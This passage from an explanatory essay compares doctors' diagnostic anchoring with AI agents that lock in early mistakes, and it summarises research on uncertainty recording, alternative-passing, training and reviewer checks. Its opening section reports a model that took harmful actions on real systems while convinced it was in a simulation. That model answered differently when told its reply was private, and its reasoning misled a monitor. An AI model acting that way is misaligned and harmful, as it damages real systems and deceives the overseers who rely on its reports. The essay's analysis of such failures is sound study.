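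The model instead interpreted such results to fit its initial belief. It took signs of real activity as evidence that the simulation was very elaborate, and treated other people's automated systems as scripted parts of the exercise. A simulation that can imitate anything is compatible with any finding, and doctors probably find it hardest to doubt diagnoses that are compatible with any finding in the same way.

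Anthropic also paused the record of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to a harmful plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. That figure fell to around 15% by about action 250 and later to close to zero, even as evidence against the model's belief accumulated. It rose again to about 40% after the system condensed the earlier part of the run into a summary, which suggests that the accumulated context partly caused the decline.

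Greater doubt didn't necessarily change what the model did. When Anthropic added evidence at one decision point that the surroundings were real, the share of reruns in which the model said they might be real rose from 11% to 88%, but it continued the harmful course of action about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet made it mostly stop.

We can't be sure that the model believed what it wrote. It admitted possible harm about twice as often when Anthropic described its answer as private (27% versus 13%), and it sometimes contradicted itself. Its written reasoning also misled a monitoring system into treating the environment as simulated.

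Another model, an internal one, spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It first concluded that it was using a replica, but later realised its mistake and stopped at once. Designers hope for this sort of self-correction, but in most reruns from the same record the model carried on.

Newer models did better in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of attempts, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. They also had the lowest rates of biased reasoning in a separate test. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

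## Designing agents that do not lock in an early mistake

Newer models may hold on to fewer mistaken beliefs, but designers can also change the procedure a model follows. They can make it record its doubts, train it to commit later, give it rival explanations to consider, or have something else check its work. Researchers have tried versions of some of these methods on doctors, and the results help predict which will work on agents.

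### Writing doubts down and acting on them

An agent usually records what it did and saw, but not how sure it was. By step 10, a guess from step 3 can look like a fact, as "heart failure" did in the notes on the woman with tuberculosis. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) introduces AUQ, a method designed to prevent this that needs no training. At each step, it works as follows.

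1. The model proposes an action, gives a confidence from 0 to 1, and explains any doubts in a sentence or two.
2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, typically between 0.8 and 0.95, the agent carries out the action.
3. If it doesn't, the agent reflects. The model rereads its own explanation, with an instruction to address those concerns, and produces three new candidates, revising each up to three times.
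4. For each distinct action, the agent adds up the confidence of the candidates that chose it and divides by three. It picks the action with the highest score.
5. If that score is still too low and the agent has been working from only its last five steps, it loads the full record and reflects again.
6. The agent stores the action, the result, the confidence and the explanation, and the model reads them before its next step.

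The fourth step scores each action on both agreement and confidence. If one candidate is "open the fridge" with a confidence of 0.9, and the other two are "check the table" with 0.7 and 0.6, the fridge scores 0.30 and the table 0.43, so the agent checks the table.

To compare confidence with success over a whole run, Zhang and colleagues scored each run's confidence in three ways, using the last step's rating, the average rating or the lowest rating. In a run with ratings of 0.95, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95, the last-step score is 0.95, the average is 0.85 and the weakest-step score is 0.60. Multiplying the ratings, as one might if every step had to be correct, would give 0.49.

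The choice matters because averaging can hide one weak step among many safe ones. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a measure of uncertainty adds up over a chain of reasoning, the total is never smaller than the uncertainty of the worst step, which is never smaller than the average. Lin and colleagues point out that even accurate ratings at each step don't guarantee an accurate figure for the run, because the errors may depend on each other.

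Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 140 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household in which an agent might have to clean an apple and put it in the fridge. The last three columns give the expected calibration error for each way of scoring a run.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Last step | Average | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 63.6% | 0.306 | 0.286 | 0.255 |
| Memory of doubts only | 65.7% | 0.109 | 0.160 | 0.104 |
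| Reflection only | 72.9% | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.131 |
| Both | 74.3% | 0.174 | 0.162 | 0.093 |

Recording doubts cut the last-step error by about two thirds, but the agent that recorded them solved only three more tasks than the plain agent. Most of the extra successes came from reflection. Noticing doubt is different from acting on it, which suggests that the certainty field Newman-Toker proposed for medical records might make doctors better calibrated without correcting many diagnoses.

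The full method was worse calibrated than memory alone on the last-step score, probably because reflection tends to raise confidence. At every threshold Zhang and colleagues compared, confidence rose in more than 90% of reflections, often by more in runs that failed. Some of that difference is harmless, since confidence in successful runs usually starts near the top of the scale and has little room to rise. But in some failed runs, the agent began with a justified doubt, thought of a plausible reason to dismiss it, and became very confident in a bad plan. Zhang and colleagues call this "delusional confirmation". The GPs who read neutral findings as support for their favourite diagnosis made a similar mistake.

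Reflection can also turn a correct result into a failure. In one task, the agent had correctly found a pen on a desk, but its confidence was slightly too low. Its reflection raised the possibility that the pen was a pencil, so it searched a drawer and ran out of steps. Zhang and colleagues think a model may treat a request to reflect as a sign that it was wrong, much as Gemma overreacted to disagreement.

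The full method solved 20 tasks that the plain agent had failed and failed five that the plain agent had solved. The paper reports these as 14.3% of the plain agent's failures and 3.6% of its successes, but those percentages are only correct as shares of all 140 tasks. The method fixed 39% of the failures and broke 6% of the successes. At those rates, it would break more tasks than it fixed for an agent that already solved more than about 87% of them. Prompts that make doctors reconsider have the same weakness on ordinary patients.

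Zhang and colleagues want the agent to reflect only when it needs to, but it did best when it reflected most of the time. When they compared thresholds with the full history available, the agent reflected 36% of the time and solved 88% of tasks at a threshold of 0.85, and reflected 77% of the time and solved 92% at 0.90. (Success rates were higher throughout this comparison than in the table above.) At the higher threshold, the method is closer to routine review than to acting on a sense of trouble.

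The method also depends on how informative an agent's confidence is, which varies a lot between tasks. In ALFWorld, even the plain agent's last-step confidence had an AUROC of 0.91. Oh and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 on simulated customer service in retail and telecoms, with another model playing the customer. The agents' average stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.69. On these tasks, an agent that reflected only when its confidence fell would often do so in the wrong runs.

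### Passing on the alternatives as well

An agent that receives only a diagnosis and a confidence score, such as "heart failure, 70%", knows there is a 30% chance of error but not which other diagnoses to consider. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore passes on a list of candidate answers, each with a weight and with numbers from the model's internal state that represent what the first agent knew about that answer.

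The receiving agent changes the weights as evidence arrives. In one version, it mixes the inherited weights with weights based only on the new evidence, then applies a learned correction to each candidate answer. Suppose an agent inherits 70% for answer A and 30% for B, and the new evidence alone suggests 20% and 80%. An equal mix gives 45% and 55%. If the correction multiplies B's weight by 1.5 and leaves A's unchanged, the result after rescaling is 35% for A and 65% for B, so the agent now favors B without having to write a long reflection.

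Shi and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. The first agent saw private evidence and passed on its candidate answers. The second agent then saw public evidence in stages but never saw the private evidence, much as a day team might know only what the night doctor wrote down.

In all eight combinations of model and question set, LProp had the best answers and the best discrimination of the five methods tested. Its AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, compared with 0.37 to 0.70 for AUQ, and it used about 61% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes). But the comparison favours LProp, because Shi and colleagues trained it on examples of each task, while AUQ uses no training. AUQ also relies on stated confidence, which Zhang and colleagues warn is less reliable in small models.

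Removing parts of LProp is a better test of the idea. On Qwen3-8B, versions that passed on only the candidates' probabilities, or a 128-token summary, corrected fewer wrong answers than the full version. The second agent seems to benefit from knowing what made each candidate plausible.

The medical evidence for including alternative diagnoses in a handover comes mainly from cases that went wrong, such as those of the woman with tuberculosis and the man with the brain tumour. These cases show how doubt can get lost, but not how many misdiagnoses a fuller handover would prevent.

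LProp would not have put tuberculosis on the list, though, because the second agent can only reweight the candidates that the first one lists. In the open-ended question set, an "other" category can gain weight when none of the candidates fits, which could at least prompt an agent to reconsider. LProp also needs access to a model's internal state, so designers who use a closed commercial model would have to pass the alternatives to the next agent in words.

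### Training a model to commit later

Designers could train models not to commit to an answer early, instead of correcting early commitment during a task. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) first measured when a model settles on an answer. They cut off the model's written reasoning at eleven evenly spaced points, from beginning to end, and made it answer immediately each time. If the forced answers matched its final answer from the start, the model had effectively decided before it reasoned.

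In two 32-billion-parameter models, reasoning that followed an early decision contained more logical flaws, as judged by another model, than reasoning in which agreement with the final answer grew gradually. On commonsense questions, the averages were 0.47 and 0.17 flaws per answer. The relative gap was smaller on legal reasoning (5.84 against 4.36), and slight on graduate-level science (2.78 against 2.50) and multi-step reasoning (1.14 against 1.05).

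Gai and colleagues then trained smaller models to reach their answers more gradually. They knew the correct answers during training, so they could measure the share of forced answers that were correct at each of six points. They multiplied the six shares by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5 and added the results to get a penalty. They multiplied this penalty by a constant and subtracted it from the model's reward for the attempt. The examples below are invented.

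| What the model does | Share of forced answers that are correct, from start to end | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works its way to the right answer | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | −0.65 (a bonus) |
| Has the right answer from the start | 1.0 throughout | 0 |
| Has a wrong answer from the start | 0 throughout | 0 |
| Talks itself out of the right answer | 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.70 |

The third row shows a gap in the method. A model that immediately locks in a wrong answer gets only the ordinary penalty for being wrong. The training discourages early commitment indirectly, by giving a larger reward for gradual progress towards the right answer.

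The new training helped most on a hard version of Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen2.5-3B solved 61.1% of problems on the first attempt after the new training, compared with 19.1% after ordinary training. Some of the gain came from partial credit for runs that reached the right answer but did not end with it. When Gai and colleagues applied the penalty only to runs that ended correctly, the gain shrank from 42 points to 24. Gains were smaller on science questions (3 to 6 points) and hard mathematics (about 3 points).

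Growing confidence can be a misleading sign of good reasoning. In several experiments, doctors' confidence also grew gradually, based on findings that had almost no diagnostic value. The training avoids this problem because it rewards progress towards an answer already known to be correct. An overseer watching an agent doesn't know the answer, so steadily rising confidence could mean either careful reasoning or information distortion. Committing early can also be right when the problem is easy.

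The trained models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and used no tools. Nothing in their tasks resembled an unexpected search result or a failed treatment, so the experiments don't show whether the training would help an agent respond to one. However, Gai and colleagues found that, before this training, early commitment was more common in larger models, so the problem is worth studying in stronger agents.

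### Keeping rivals alive and assigning a critic

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, considers rival diagnoses as part of its procedure. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how one language model plays all five doctors on a panel.

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, with probabilities, and updates it after every finding.
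- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for anchoring and contrary evidence, and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship objects to expensive tests that would add little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the tests exist and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, commits to a diagnosis.

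Nori and colleagues tested it on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient, and a separate model revealed other findings only on request. On its own, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, was right in 78.6% of cases, and its tests and visits cost an average of $7,850 per case. As a panel, it was right in 81.9% of cases, at an average cost of $4,735. That gain in accuracy could be due to chance, although the panel significantly improved the accuracy of most of the weaker models. Combining several panels raised o3's accuracy to 85.5%.

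In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, o3 fixed on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, it asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it.

Microsoft published newer results in Science in October 2026. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the system was right in 83% of the difficult cases and 80% of a separate set from emergency departments, and notes that the simulation didn't establish what would happen to patients. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that generalist doctors got 22% of the difficult cases right without reference materials and 36% with them, and 47% of the emergency cases. The comparison left out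 the specialists who would normally handle such difficult cases.

These scores are weak evidence of what the critic contributes. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) attributes much of the improvement to stronger underlying models and a further gain to the panel. The five versions that Nori and colleagues describe differ in their budget, in whether they can order tests, and in the number of panels, but none removes only Dr. Challenger. Nori and colleagues credit Dr. Challenger and Dr. Hypothesis with keeping the panel from anchoring, but they based their judgment on reading cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed. The press accounts of the Science paper don't separate the critic's contribution either.

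There is some support for raising alternatives early. In the hand sanitizer case, Dr. Hypothesis was the first to suggest that the patient might have swallowed something in hospital, and did so in the first round. This fits the trial in which GPs benefited from seeing a list of diagnoses before they had a favourite.

The medical evidence for a critic is weaker. Looking for contrary evidence gave no clear advantage in the trial by Mamede and colleagues. The two residents who challenged the diagnosis of heart failure were right, but nobody had to act on what they said. A model that gives in too easily to criticism could also end up like the vagabonding anaesthetists, who considered many explanations without testing any properly.

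### Checks that don't wait for doubt

A confidently wrong agent won't trigger a review, so designers can also schedule checks at set points, whatever the agent's confidence. Surgeons do this when they plan to slow down at a step that is always risky. An agent could stop for a check before it deletes data or makes a payment, and after it receives a summary of earlier work.

A scheduled review doesn't help much if the agent only has to say whether it is sure. Zhang and colleagues tested a comparison agent that had to review its proposed action at every step and replace it if it seemed wrong. It solved 66.4% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 63.6% for the plain agent. On an online shopping task, the figures were 33.4% and 29.3%. Zhang and colleagues observe that such agents often approve their own action without much thought or abandon a correct one.

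The full AUQ method also reviewed most steps at its highest thresholds, but it gave the model a specific doubt to address and several candidates to compare. How the model reviews a step may therefore matter more than how often it does so. Generating several candidates helps even without a specific doubt. An agent that sampled six actions at each step and took a majority vote solved 69.5% of the ALFWorld tasks.

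Outside tests do not rely on the agent's judgment. In the emergency simulation, a routine heart tracing would probably have exposed the wrong diagnosis even when the physician suspected nothing. Similarly, a coding agent can run its program, and a research agent could open the original source of a claim. But the test has to be independent of the mistake. An agent that has misread what a customer wants can write tests based on the same misreading, and its program will pass them.

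Designers can also stop an agent from committing to an answer before it has collected certain evidence. This greatly improved accuracy in the clinical cases that Feng and colleagues reran. Unlike Feng and colleagues, designers won't normally know when the evidence is sufficient, but they can often specify a minimum, such as reproducing a bug before trying to fix it.

The third kind of check is a reviewer who hasn't seen the first conclusion. Gemma reconsidered much more often when its earlier answer was hidden, and fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 recognised signs of a real system that the original copy had explained away. But a new copy isn't a fresh reviewer if it has already seen the solution, as the overconfident copies that judged finished code had.

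A review of this kind might have four steps.

1. Give a new copy of the model the original task and the raw results so far, without the first agent's interpretation or plan.
2. Ask it what is going on, before it sees what the first agent thinks.
3. Compare the two interpretations.
4. If they differ, choose a test whose result would be different under each, and run it before the agent continues.

The fourth step matters because an agent may have doubts without changing what it does, as with Mythos 5. A reviewer therefore needs the power to pause the agent. The experiments with hidden answers and fresh copies support the first two steps, but they didn't test whether the whole procedure would stop an early mistake from ruining a run.

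In medicine, independent second readings have had only modest success.

### Where the comparison with doctors breaks down

Some of these checks are much easier to run on agents than on people. A designer can run the same task ten times, or copy an agent at a decision point and have each copy pursue a different explanation. A doctor can't return a patient to the same starting point to try treating a second disease, or forget having read the handover note. Kostopoulou and colleagues used a separate control group to measure information distortion in GPs, but a designer can remove an agent's leading answer from its context and ask again.

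Reruns and branches are safe only while the agent can undo its actions. Two instances of the agent can test rival explanations of a bug in separate copies of a program, but they shouldn't both email the same customer.

Copies of one model may also share its errors, so their agreement can be very weak evidence that they are right. If three reviewers each miss 30% of mistakes, and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same mistake only 2.7% of the time. But suppose 20% of mistakes are undetectable to every copy of the model, and each copy independently misses 12.5% of the rest. One copy still misses 30% of mistakes overall, but three together miss just over 20%, and adding a hundred more would barely reduce that.

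The agent that Mehta and Datta tested had such blind spots. On some questions, it gave mostly the same wrong answer across repeated runs. A majority vote would have confirmed these mistakes, and so would AUQ's scoring, which rewards agreement. The five doctors in MAI-DxO are also all the same model. Using a different model as the reviewer should help if its blind spots are different. A test that doesn't depend on any model's judgment should also help.

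Doctors share blind spots too, since many learned from similar textbooks. But colleagues have seen different patients, and a specialist may know a disease that a generalist has never seen. A second copy of a model has the same knowledge as the first unless the designer gives it other sources or tools.

Agents can also get more feedback than doctors. Many doctors never learn that they were wrong, but a developer can score thousands of runs and train a model on the results. Hathidara's small model became much better at predicting its own failures this way, so poor self-monitoring among doctors doesn't mean that agents can't improve. An agent's stated doubts also may not work like a person's. What Mythos 5 admitted depended partly on whether Anthropic called its answer private, so a designer should check that an agent's stated confidence predicts failure before using it as a trigger.

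Both fields also rely heavily on hard cases, where reconsidering looks most useful. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of their 304 patients was healthy, so they couldn't measure how often the panel would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. An agent that does routine work may reach more correct conclusions at first, which reconsidering could then overturn.

The ratings in the last column are judgments about how well the evidence supports using each lesson in agents.

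| Lesson | Evidence from people | Evidence from agents | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record doubts and pass them on | Doubt disappeared at handovers in cases that went wrong | Zhang and colleagues: calibration error fell from 0.306 to 0.109, but success barely rose | Moderate for calibration, weak for correcting mistakes |
| Pass on alternatives as well as a score | The same cases; the tuberculosis team inherited no rival diagnosis | Shi and colleagues: best of five methods in all eight settings, with small models | Moderate for question answering, untested on long tasks |
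| Reflect when confidence falls | Doctors are wrong more often when unsure, but many errors are confident | Zhang and colleagues: 74.3% of tasks solved instead of 63.6%, with some correct work spoiled | Moderate where confidence is informative |
| Train against early commitment | No close equivalent; feedback on answers had mixed results | Gai and colleagues: large gains on one puzzle, smaller ones elsewhere, without tools | Weak for agents so far |
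| Raise alternatives early | An early list raised GPs' accuracy from 63% to 69% | Nori and colleagues: the whole panel improved most models | Moderate |
| Assign a critic | Looking for contrary evidence had no clear advantage | No published comparison cited here isolates Dr. Challenger | Weak |
| Review at set points | A second look raised scores from 0.22 to 0.26 | Zhang and colleagues: a general check at every step raised success from 63.6% to 66.4% | Weak for general questions |
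| Require outside tests or evidence | A routine heart tracing could expose an error nobody suspected | Feng and colleagues: blocking early answers raised accuracy by 30 to 48 points in the affected cases | Fairly strong, if the test is independent of the mistake |
| Use a reviewer who hasn't seen the conclusion | Extra mammogram readings found somewhat more cancers | Hidden answers and fresh copies made models more open to contrary evidence | Moderate for noticing mistakes, untested for rescuing a run |
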